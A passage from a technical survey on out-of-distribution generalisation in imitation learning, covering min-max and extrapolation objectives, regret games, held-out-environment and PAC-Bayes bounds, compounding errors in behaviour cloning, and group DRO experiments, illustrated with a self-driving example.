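| Error of the road policy | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Min-max training and average-loss training both select the lamp policy, whose worst training error is 10%. More recordings from the first two towns would not change this choice. Letting the policy combine both cues would not change it either if their errors are independent, because in both training towns the lamp is more likely to be right when the cues disagree.

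The lamp agrees with the expert between 90% and 95% of the time in every mixture of the training towns, but only 10% of the time in the third town. The towns are otherwise the same, so the distance from the third town to the nearest mixture is $0.90-0.10=0.80$. The lamp policy's worst training error is 0.10, so the bound is $0.10+0.80=0.90$, which is exactly its error in the third town. No bound that uses only the worst training error and this distance can be tighter.

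For the road policy, the same calculation gives a bound of $0.15+0.80=0.95$, although its true error is 0.15. The distance term is the same for every policy, so the min-max policy always has the lowest bound. Here that is the lamp policy, so the bound gives no reason to prefer the road policy.

Recordings without expert actions would give some warning. If their errors are independent, the lamp and the road view agree in at least 78% of situations in the training towns and in 22% in the third town. An engineer with only the observations from that town would find a distance of 0.56. This is large enough to cause concern but understates the true distance, because the engineer cannot tell from the observations which cue has gone wrong.

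Krueger and colleagues report an experimental case of the same kind, using images of handwritten digits. The model must tell low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9), and every digit is red or green. Green digits are high 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A rule based on shape alone is right at most 75% of the time. Min-max training reached 88.9% accuracy in the training environments but 22.3% in the test environment, where random guessing would give 50%. Average-loss training did slightly worse in the test environment, at 17.1%.

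### Extrapolating with negative weights

The lamp policy's error differs between the two training environments, while the road policy's is the same in both. The min-max objective does not use this information. Krueger and colleagues do, by assuming that future environments may vary in the same directions as the training environments, only further. Their objective allows the weights to be negative, down to $-\alpha$, as long as they still add up to one.

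With $m$ training environments, the worst choice of weights is easy to find. Give every environment the minimum weight $-\alpha$, and then give the remaining $1+m\alpha$ to the environment with the highest loss. The objective becomes

$$\min_\pi\Big[(1+m\alpha)\max_e R_e(\pi)-\alpha\sum_e R_e(\pi)\Big].$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues state this in a second proposition and note that the worst case again comes from a finite list of candidates, one for each training environment. When $\alpha=0$, the objective is the ordinary min-max objective. With two towns, a policy's score is its higher loss plus $\alpha$ times the gap between its two losses. The lamp policy scores $0.10+0.05\alpha$ and the road policy scores 0.15, so the road policy has the lower score once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.

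At $\alpha=1$, the weights can be $-1$ on town 1 and $2$ on town 2. These weights describe a town where the lamp agrees with the expert $2\times0.90-0.95=85\%$ of the time, as often as the road view does. To describe the third town, where the lamp agrees 10% of the time, the weights would have to be $-16$ and $17$, which requires $\alpha$ of at least 16. The objective can therefore select the right policy at a much smaller $\alpha$ than it needs to include the third town. But for $\alpha$ between 1 and 16, it does not bound the lamp policy's error in that town.

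This success depends on how the training towns differ. If the lamp had been 95% reliable in both, its losses would have been equal and no value of $\alpha$ would have raised its score. The method can also reject the road policy when one town is harder than the other. Suppose that fog raises the road policy's error in town 2 from 15% to 25%. Its score becomes $0.25+0.10\alpha$, which is higher than the lamp policy's for every $\alpha$. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a poor fit from unavoidable noise, and it performed badly in tests where the noise differed between environments.

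Some combinations also describe no possible environment. If roundabouts make up 10% of situations in town 1 and 2% in town 2, weights of $-1$ and 2 give them a probability of $-6\%$. Training can still minimise the weighted sum of losses, but that sum is not the loss in any possible environment.

On the coloured digits, extrapolation raised test accuracy from 22.3% to 66.1%. Some results in that comparison came from settings tuned on the test environment, which an engineer facing a new town could not do. Krueger and colleagues also tested a variant that penalises the variance of the training losses on DomainBed, a benchmark suite for transfer to new environments, and chose its settings using only data from the training environments. It scored 52.1% on the coloured digits, against 52.0% for average-loss training, and the two methods differed by less than a percentage point on three other image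 datasets. This is to be expected from the lamp example, in which an engineer cannot tell from the recordings which $\alpha$ is right and will keep choosing the lamp if she selects $\alpha$ by accuracy in the training towns.

### A game with many rounds

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that a single round against a worst-case opponent is a poor model of most changes of environment, since nature rarely selects the worst one on purpose. It also fails to show why extrapolation should be harder than interpolation. They therefore study a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses a policy $\pi_t$, an opponent chooses weights $\lambda_t$ on a fixed set of environments, and the learner incurs the weighted loss. The learner can then retrain before the next round. Its regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single policy in hindsight:

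$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T R_{\lambda_t}(\pi_t)-\min_\pi\sum_{t=1}^T R_{\lambda_t}(\pi).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average loss eventually matches that of the best fixed policy. The results depend on what the opponent may do.

| Opponent's weights | Growth of regret that no learner can beat | Method that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative (mixtures) | $\log T$ | Average-loss training on all environments so far |
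| Some negative, chosen after seeing the policy | $T$ | None does better |
| Some negative, all fixed before the game | $\sqrt T$ | Average-loss training with random noise added to the objective |

For mixtures, average-loss training therefore achieves the optimal regret rate, and another round after $t$ environments adds regret of order $1/t$. A learner that knows which environments the opponent can mix cannot achieve a better rate.

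Negative weights make the computation much harder, because subtracting one bowl-shaped loss from another can leave a surface with many separate valleys. Rosenfeld and colleagues use two such losses to encode the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. A fast method for keeping regret low would then give a fast approximate solution to that problem, which is NP-hard. The difficulty remains even when the opponent fixes all its choices in advance. The noisy method in the last row achieves its rate only with an oracle, a hypothetical procedure that solves each difficult minimisation.

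These theorems assume that every environment's loss is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The loss of a neural network policy does not satisfy this assumption. The $\log T$ lower limit also requires an upper bound on the curvature, and it vanishes if one set of parameters is best in all the environments.

A larger difference from the offline setting is that the learner sees each new environment and can retrain. The lamp example illustrates this, although a choice between two fixed policies is too simple for the theorems to cover. After one round in each of the three towns, the lamp policy's errors add up to 1.05 and the road policy's to 0.45. Average-loss training would switch to the road policy after a single bad round. An engineer who deploys one policy without retraining could not make that switch, and the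 optimality result does not limit the first-round loss.

Average-loss training is optimal in Rosenfeld and colleagues' game, yet it often fails in practice. They suggest that reweighting the training environments may therefore be the wrong way to model a truly new one.

### Environments drawn at random

A different premise concerns how the environments came to be in the sample. Suppose that an engineer picks towns at random from a large population, sets $n$ of them aside, and trains a policy on the rest. Once the policy is fixed, nothing distinguishes the $n$ held-out towns from a new random town. Each of these $n+1$ towns is equally likely to have the highest loss, so

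$$\Pr\Big[R_{\text{new}}(\pi)>\max_{i\le n}R_i(\pi)\Big]\le\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Ties can only lower the probability. With 4 held-out towns the limit is 20%, with 19 it is 5%, and with 99 it is 1%. The policy can be a neural network of any size, and the new town doesn't have to resemble a mixture of the others.

Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result of this kind for prediction intervals in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*. They fit a model on some environments. For each held-out environment, they find the error level that a chosen share of examples, such as 90%, do not exceed. A high quantile of these errors sets the width of the interval. With the failure probability set to $1/(n+1)$, that quantile is the maximum over the held-out environments. Examples within an environment may depend on one another, which suits driving data, where consecutive moments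 are alike. But the environments must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A company that starts in dry cities with wide streets and expands to harder ones violates this assumption, because its next city is likely to be harder than those it has held out.

The environments used in training do not count towards $n$, because the policy has adapted to them and not to the new one. For example, a policy that memorises the recordings from 99 towns and acts at random elsewhere has a worst training loss of zero. Its loss in a new town will almost certainly be higher, but the formula with $n = 99$ would wrongly put the probability of this at no more than 1%. Choosing between policies by their held-out losses causes a milder form of this problem. If an engineer compares $K$ policies on the same $n$ towns and keeps one, the limit rises to $K/(n+1)$, so comparing two policies on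 19 towns doubles it from 5% to 10%.

The bound limits how often a new town is worse than the held-out ones, but not how much worse it can be. Suppose that 1% of all towns have reversed brake lamps. A random sample of 19 held-out towns has about an 83% chance of including none of them. The lamp policy would then probably pass its test with a worst error near 10%, but have a 90% error rate in one new town out of a hundred. The bound's probability is also an average over possible samples of towns. Duchi and colleagues show that such coverage can hold only approximately for each environment separately.

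When there are only a few towns, holding some out leaves even fewer for training. As an alternative, Duchi and colleagues propose refitting the model once for each environment, leaving that environment out, and widening the interval to include all the resulting predictions. This gave smaller intervals than a single split when training environments were scarce, but it does not bound the loss of any single policy.

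The scenario approach, a theory of decisions based on random samples, rests on the idea that training environments can provide evidence about new ones when only a few of them determine the policy. It treats the min-max objective as a search for a policy and the smallest number $h$ such that $R_e(\pi)\le h$ in every training environment. A new environment breaks the guarantee if its loss exceeds $h$. For convex problems with a unique solution and independently drawn environments, *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software tool for such problems, gives a limit on the probability of breaking the guarantee. The limit depends on $k$, the smallest number of training environments that would have produced the same solution by themselves.

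With 100 training towns and $k=3$, the formula guarantees with 99% confidence that at most about 12.4% of new towns have a loss above $h$. For a fixed policy and 100 held-out towns, the limit is 4.5%, but the engineer then needs other towns for training. If the solution depends on every training town, as it does when the policy memorises them, the formula's limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

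Assif, Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case*, extend guarantees of this type to some non-convex problems, but warn that random sampling can miss the worst cases. In their test problem, each case is a random point with coordinates between −1 and 1, and in the worst cases every coordinate lies between −1/2 and 1/2. A random point with many coordinates almost never meets that condition, so the error in the estimated worst case grew with the number of coordinates, even though the problem was convex. Towns also differ in many respects, so a random sample of them may miss rare combinations that cause trouble.

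### Bounds on average performance

An engineer who cares about average performance over new environments can use PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to derive a guarantee from the training environments without requiring a convex problem. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) applied it to robots in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, which gave one of the earliest results of this kind for imitation. They bounded the cost of performing a task, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of the imitation loss.

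The method works with a probability distribution over policies. Behaviour cloning first produces a starting distribution $Q_0$, from which the robot can draw varied ways of doing the task. The robot then practises in $N$ fresh simulated environments, and training shifts the distribution to a new one, $Q$. Let $\hat C(Q)$ be the average cost in those $N$ environments and $C(Q)$ the expected cost in a new one. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the environments,

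$$C(Q)\le\hat C(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)$, measures how far training has moved the distribution from $Q_0$. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a policy that has to move far from the cloned behaviour to fit the $N$ environments. Training minimises the whole right-hand side, so it balances the two terms. With $N=500$ and $\delta=0.01$, the square root is at least 0.092 even if the distribution does not move. Ren and colleagues used a tighter version of the bound for their final figures, which hold with 99% confidence.

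| Task | Practice environments | Success after cloning only | Guaranteed success | Measured success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 2,000 | 84.2% | 90.4% | 94.5% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 2,000 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| Navigating around furniture | 1,000 | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% |

The guarantees are close to the measured results, given that the policies are neural networks that act on camera or depth images. Adding environments mainly tightened the guarantee. On the hard pushing task, going from 500 to 2,000 environments raised guaranteed success from 75.4% to 81.0%, while measured success hardly changed (86.3% to 86.4%).

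The environments in these experiments differed only in limited ways. All the navigation took place in one simulated home, with a different table and chair in different positions each time. The mugs were rescaled versions of 50 designs, divided between demonstration, practice and testing, so the 500 practice mugs were less varied than 500 independent designs would be. The theorem assumes that practice and test environments are drawn independently from the same distribution, and it does not cover a move to a different home.

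The guarantee also doesn't cover the move from simulation to a real robot, which Ren and colleagues tested without further training. A real arm tried to grasp 25 mugs in each of three trials and succeeded 100%, 100% and 96% of the time. On the easy pushing task, the guarantee was 88.8% and the three trials gave 80.0%, 86.7% and 93.3%. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics caused the two results below the guarantee. But each trial had only 15 blocks, and the combined result of 39 successes out of 45 is also about what chance would produce if the guarantee held.

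The guarantee is for an average, so a policy with a 93% success rate could still fail every time on 7% of mugs. The method also requires practice runs in which the cost is measured, so an engineer in the offline setting cannot use it in this form.

Later work has mostly tried to get stronger guarantees from fewer environments. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models* (2021) builds a better starting distribution from artificially generated environments and reserves the real ones for the bound. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) applies the approach to reinforcement learning and notes the advantage of basing the starting distribution on earlier data. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) describes PAC-Bayes bounds as both a certificate and a training objective for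 robot policies. *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (2025) takes a different approach, bounding the gap between training and test performance by how much information the network's internal features retain about its inputs and its training set. It recommends collecting more varied expert actions for similar observations, as well as more varied observations.

These results all concern populations of environments, so finding out how well a policy works in one particular kitchen requires running the robot there. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) calculates a lower limit on a cloned policy's success rate from a small number of such runs. If 20 runs out of 20 succeed, the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives a success rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence, and the paper's method gives a slightly tighter limit. The runs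 must be independent and take place under the same conditions. A tester violates these assumptions by continuing until the results look good, or by working through sunset while the light changes. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) instead estimates the average over many environments, combining a few real tests with many simulated ones to narrow the range of uncertainty.

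## From matching the expert's actions to completing the task

Even when the recordings come from the town where the policy will be used, they cover only situations the expert reached. A good driver's recordings rarely include the view from a car that has drifted half a metre towards the kerb, and a low imitation loss does not limit the policy's errors there. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) credits Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, with first observing the problem in 1989, and notes that it keeps recurring in self-driving. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), closed-loop success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations that come up during execution.

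### How one mistake can spoil the rest of a run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's at step $t$, in situations the expert reaches, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the $T$ steps. A bound on the extra cost follows from three observations:

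1. Start the policy and the expert $\pi_E$ in the same situation, with the same luck, so that equal actions have equal consequences. The two runs are then identical until the policy first chooses a different action.
2. At the moment of that first difference, the policy is still in a situation that the expert also reached. The probability that the first difference comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
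3. In the worst case, every step from $t$ onwards costs the policy 1 and the expert nothing, which adds $T-t+1$.

Adding up the possibilities gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

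With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, the bound is $100^2\times0.01=100$, which is also the largest possible cost of 100 steps, so the bound is uninformative. Some policies do reach it. Suppose a policy always takes the wrong first turn but matches the expert at the other 99 steps of every recording. Its error rate is 1%, but if it cannot get back from the wrong road, its cost is 100.

Mistakes do less harm when they are spread evenly. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake and no mistake is recoverable, 63% of runs contain a mistake and the expected cost is about 37. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a milder example, in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input. With the same error rate and length, the formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, while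 the error rate alone would suggest one.

The bound is $T\varepsilon$ times the largest possible cost, so it is informative only if the policy averages fewer than one mistake per recorded run. A ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second has 6,000 steps, so the error rate must be below one in 6,000.

The bound is much lower if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes and the error rate is measured in situations that the policy itself reaches. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is this error rate, and that one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u=3$, the bound is 3 instead of 100. DAgger collects the expert's answers in those situations, but an engineer with only recordings cannot measure this error rate.

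### What the bound implies for the worst training environment

The derivation applies to each environment separately. If environment $e$ has error rate $\varepsilon_e$ and runs of length $T$, and the min-max objective achieves $\max_e\varepsilon_e=\varepsilon$, then

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}\big[J_e(\pi)-J_e(\pi_{E,e})\big]\ \le\ T^2\varepsilon.$$

The result also covers logarithmic loss. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the error rate of a policy that samples its actions never exceeds its logarithmic loss, because $1-p\le-\ln p$ for any probability $p$. Over 100 steps, a worst-case loss of 0.0001 limits the extra cost to 1 in every training town, while a worst-case loss of 0.01 gives no useful limit in any of them.

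In a new town, the policy's error rate can exceed its worst training error rate $\varepsilon$ by at most $d$, the town's total variation distance from the nearest mixture. The extra cost is therefore at most $T^2(\varepsilon+d)$. Over 100 steps, a distance of 0.01 makes this bound useless, even if the policy is perfect in training.

Towns may also differ in the length of a typical journey. Suppose town A has an error rate of 0.5% and journeys of 50 steps, and town B has 0.1% and 500 steps. The bound is 12.5 out of 50 in A and 250 out of 500 in B. The min-max objective concentrates on A, although the guarantee is weaker in B.

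*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound for a policy cloned from many tasks with different dynamics. This bound also multiplies the error rate by the length of the run and the range of the total reward. One part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrated tasks, and also shrinks if the demonstrator knows less about the particular task. In the paper's experiments, hiding some of that information from the demonstrator produced policies that worked better on new tasks. However, like the PAC-Bayes guarantee, the bound applies to the average across tasks, so the policy could do much worse on a single task.

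### Counting runs instead of steps

Over runs of $T=100$ steps, a policy with a 1% error rate per step could make all its mistakes in one run out of a hundred, or exactly one mistake in every run. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) distinguishes these cases by the probability $\rho$ that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. If the total cost of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the policy's cost exceeds the expert's by at most $R\rho$ on average. With $R=100$, this bound is 1 for the first policy and 100 for the second.

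For deterministic policies, $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. An engineer can therefore estimate $\rho$ in each training environment by counting the held-out recordings with at least one mistake.

Foster and colleagues then show that training with logarithmic loss keeps $\rho$ small. If the learner chooses among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies using $n$ recorded runs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the extra cost is at most

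$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates and 99% confidence, about 1,530 runs limit the extra cost to a tenth of $R$, whether each run has 100 steps or 10,000. The standard analysis, which counts wrong actions, gives a bound with an additional factor of $T$. When every step can cost 1, so that $R=T$, the number of runs needed for a given total cost grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. Ross and Bagnell's inequality still holds for a policy with a given error rate per step, and the improvement is in how much the learner can learn from $n$ recorded runs.

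The theorem requires a deterministic expert and a set of candidates that includes the expert's own policy. The candidates should also use the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network does, because otherwise $\ln|\Pi|$ tends to grow with $T$. With a stochastic expert, the number of runs needed can again grow with $T^2$.

Using one policy for several towns may well violate the requirement that the candidates include the expert, as on the unmarked road that could be in Boston or Singapore. Suppose the best candidate makes mistakes at 1% of steps. The general guarantee for cloning then includes a term $RT\times0.01$, which is again 100 when $R=T=100$, and more recordings do not reduce it. Foster and colleagues remove the factor of $T$ only under a stricter measure of how closely some candidate matches the expert.

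Their experiments fit this account. When the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, longer runs did not increase its shortfall in a simulated walking task or in the arcade game Beam Rider. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length, but longer sequences also required a more complex expert.

### Actions that can never match exactly

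A steering angle is continuous, so a learned policy will almost never reproduce it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a learning problem in which $n$ examples reduce the average error to about $1/n$, yet the prediction is exactly right with probability zero. In such a case $\rho=1$, and the bound $R\rho$ is uninformative. A useful bound has to account for how a small deviation develops over time.

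They study systems that seem safe in this respect because the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. Even so, they construct a family of such systems in which a learner can achieve a small imitation error $\varepsilon$, but in at least one system the extra cost over $T$ steps is at least of order $1.05^T\varepsilon$, up to a cap. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result holds for every offline training method that returns a smooth, memoryless policy whose randomness, if any, does not depend on the situation.

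The proof uses two systems that produce identical expert recordings because the expert never strays in one direction. The learner's small errors push it in that direction, where it has no data. Any smooth policy that fits the recordings makes deviations grow in at least one of the two systems. A policy that does nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a system of this kind, and every learned policy did worse than random actions. The policies' performance in use worsened during training even as their loss on held-out recordings fell.

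The next table compares the assumptions behind these results.

| Result | Measure of imitation | Main conditions | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Error rate $\varepsilon$ per step | Cost per step between 0 and 1 | At most $T^2\varepsilon$ |
| Foster and colleagues | Logarithmic loss on $n$ runs | Deterministic expert among the candidates; parameters shared across steps | At most of order $R/n$ |
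| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable systems | Average distance $\varepsilon$ from the expert's action | Continuous actions; smooth policy without memory | At least of order $1.05^T\varepsilon$ in some systems, up to a cap |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, systems unstable without control | Average distance $\varepsilon$ from the expert's action | Continuous actions; any offline method; enough dimensions | At least of order $2^T\varepsilon$ in some systems, up to a cap |

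The upper bounds rely on exactly matching the expert's actions, which is possible with a short list of actions such as "brake" and "drive on". The exponential results concern the distance between actions, which can be tiny even when no action matches exactly. Rounding steering angles to a fixed list would make exact matches possible, but the rounding error could itself grow exponentially. The exponential results also concern the worst systems in a family. The walking task of Foster and colleagues has continuous actions, yet its shortfall did not grow with length.

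### Better recordings, or fewer reactions

Exponential growth is avoidable if the recordings are varied enough. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the expert's situations are sufficiently spread out and the expert corrects disturbances, the bound for ordinary cloning has only a factor of $T$. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the recordings include corrections. This works even if the system is unstable without control, but the noise has to be added while the expert is demonstrating. With only existing logs, an engineer can at most discourage the policy from leaving familiar situations, as Bica and colleagues do with an extra training term.

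Zhang and colleagues also analyse action chunking, in which a policy plans several actions and carries them out before using a new observation. If the system is stable without control, a long enough chunk lets a deviation fade before the policy can react in a way that makes it worse. They argue that many robots meet this stability condition because a low-level controller moves the arm to each commanded position.

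Measurements give less reason for confidence. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action at many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank. Most measurements were inconclusive, but in the rest the deviation grew more often than it shrank. Letting the policy replan at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) questions the usual explanation that chunks help by reducing the number of decisions. Policies that decided at every step from delayed observations performed about as well as chunking policies and had the same theoretical reduction in error growth.

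### When interaction helps

DAgger lets the expert correct the learner's mistakes, but this is a less clear advantage than it once seemed. Foster and colleagues prove that if the candidate policies include the expert's and share parameters across steps, no interactive method can improve on their cloning guarantee for every set of candidates. Interaction can still help in particular cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first action is very hard to predict but a mistake is easy to correct at the second step, so an interactive learner can learn the correction and ignore the first action.

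Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, identify a more general benefit of interaction when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. The learner may still be able to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward after each possible action if the expert then takes over. This function can be much simpler than the policy because it doesn't depend on how the expert chooses between equally good actions. Their algorithm, OVI, uses expert actions collected along the learner's own runs and needs only a set of candidate value functions that includes the right one. They also prove that interaction is necessary here, by giving a family of two-step tasks with just two candidate value functions in which the number of recordings an offline learner needs grows in proportion to the number of possible situations.

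They tested this on four simulated tasks, using experts with 64 neurons in each of two layers and learners with as few as two. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner was as large as the expert but got worse as it shrank. OVI still did well at the smallest size. This does not conflict with the theorem of Foster and colleagues, which assumes the learner can represent the expert's policy.

A policy that has to serve several towns may also be unable to copy every expert, even if its network is large. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner that must make some mistakes has to interact with the environment to find out which ones seriously hurt its performance. The imitation loss does not measure this, and the harmful mistakes may differ from town to town.

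### The same error in two towns

Suppose that the expert always drives exactly along the centre of the lane, so the recordings contain no deviations. The learned policy adds a small sideways error $b_e$ at every step in town $e$ and does not react to its own position. Its distance from the centre then follows

$$d_{t+1}=g_e\,d_t+b_e,\qquad d_0=0.$$

In town A, grooves in the road guide the car back towards the centre, and $g_A=0.5$. In town B, the surface slopes away from the centre, and $g_B=1.1$. An engineer can choose between two policies. The imitation loss is squared error, with the error measured in metres.

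| | Error per step in A | Error per step in B | Worst imitation loss | Distance in A after 20 steps | Distance in B after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 cm | 1 cm | 0.0100 (A) | 20 cm | 57 cm |
| Policy 2 | 5 cm | 2 cm | 0.0025 (A) | 10 cm | 115 cm |

Both policies have their highest imitation loss in town A and their worst outcome in town B. The min-max objective selects policy 2, whose worst loss is a quarter of policy 1's. But a 1.8-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre lane has only 85 cm to spare on each side, and in town B policy 2 leaves the lane within 20 steps. Policy 1 stays in the lane for those 20 steps, though it would leave at step 24 of a longer drive.

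After 20 steps, the distance from the centre is about 2 times the error per step in town A and 57 times in town B. Multiplying each town's squared loss by the square of this factor would make policy 1 optimal under the objective. But the factor depends on $g_e$, which cannot be estimated from recordings in which the car never leaves the centre. Closed-loop tests, such as those in driving benchmarks, would reveal the difference.

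Teaching the policy to steer back does not always solve the problem. In a simplified version of an example by Simchowitz and colleagues, $g_e$ is $1.1$ in one town and $-1.1$ in the other. Without steering, a deviation stays on the same side in the first town and switches sides at every step in the second. If the policy adds a correction of $-k\,d_t$, the factors become $1.1-k$ and $-1.1-k$. With $k=0.6$ they are $0.5$ and $-1.7$, so deviations fade in the first town and grow faster than before in the second. For any $k$, at least one factor has a size of 1.1 or more, so deviations still grow in at least one town. A policy that recognises the town, or remembers how the car moved after its last action, can choose a different correction in each.

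Even a perfect copy of an expert can fail when the dynamics change. In a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues, two systems each have an expert that keeps the system stable, and both experts act identically along the recorded path. A copy of the first expert therefore has zero imitation loss in the second system, but any small disturbance there in the direction missing from the recordings more than doubles at every step. Training for a range of possible dynamics can help only if that range includes the relevant change.

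Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, instead let the policy stop. Their method needs runs by an expert in the training environment, with actions recorded, and observations of the same expert in the new environment, without actions, such as dashcam footage from a new city. The method first finds the candidate policies that match every recorded action. It then executes one of them, compares it with a small selection of the others, and stops at the first situation where any policy in that selection would act differently.

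With $n$ runs from each environment, the method bounds the share of runs it stops in the training environment and the extra cost before stopping in the new one, as a fraction of the largest possible cost. Both bounds are of order $\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. This version of the guarantee requires deterministic policies and an expert who follows the same rule in both environments, but the paper extends it to random policies and to experts whose rules differ between environments. The extra cost excludes anything that happens after the policy stops, which matters when stopping is dangerous, as it is for a car in the middle of a motorway.

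## Why a policy can fit every training environment and fail in a new one

After training, an engineer knows the policy's loss $\hat R_e(\pi)$ on the recordings from each training environment. The loss in a new environment $e'$ can differ from the worst of these for three reasons. Take any mixture $q$ of the training environments, and write $R_q$ for the policy's loss on it. Then

$$R_{e'}-\max_e\hat R_e=\underbrace{\big(\max_e R_e-\max_e\hat R_e\big)}_{\text{fresh-data gap}}+\underbrace{\big(R_q-\max_e R_e\big)}_{\text{mixture gap}}+\underbrace{\big(R_{e'}-R_q\big)}_{\text{new-environment gap}}.$$

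The fresh-data gap is how much the worst loss rises from the training recordings to new recordings from the same environments. The mixture gap comes from changing the proportions of those environments, and the new-environment gap comes from anything the mixture does not reproduce.

Suppose a policy has losses of 0.02 and 0.03 on its training recordings from two towns, 0.20 and 0.30 on fresh recordings from the same towns, and 0.90 in a third town. Its loss on an even mixture of the first two towns is 0.25. The fresh-data gap is 0.27, the mixture gap is −0.05 and the new-environment gap is 0.65.

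The min-max objective directly addresses only changes in the proportions of the training environments. By the earlier result on mixtures, the mixture gap is never positive, so a low worst-case loss guarantees a low loss on every mixture of those environments. Neither this objective nor average-loss training directly addresses the other two gaps.

### When every training loss is zero

A policy that fits every recording perfectly minimises both the average and the worst-case loss, so neither objective can be used to choose between such policies. A large enough network can fit the recordings perfectly even if the expert was inconsistent, because two camera images are almost never identical and the network can memorise the action that went with each one.

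Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem in classification, with the hair-colour task and two others. In each task, an irrelevant attribute usually accompanies the right answer:

- For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land.
- In CelebA, the hair-colour task, blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.
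- In MultiNLI, the task of comparing two sentences, words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. In 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, one sentence contains such a word but the pair agrees.

They made one group for each combination of answer and attribute, trained standard networks with both objectives, and measured accuracy in the worst group on new examples.

| Task | Average loss, full training | Group DRO, full training | Average loss, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
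|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After full training, every model classified at least 99.0% of its worst training group correctly, so these failures were almost invisible in the training data. Early stopping keeps the networks from fitting all of that data, and the two objectives then produce different models. On Waterbirds, the average-loss model that stopped early classified only 7.1% of its worst training group correctly, compared with 74.2% for group DRO. Group DRO improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points, compared with average-loss training that also stopped early.

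These are all fresh-data gaps, because the new examples came from the same groups as the training examples. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that early stopping helps in an environment outside the training set.

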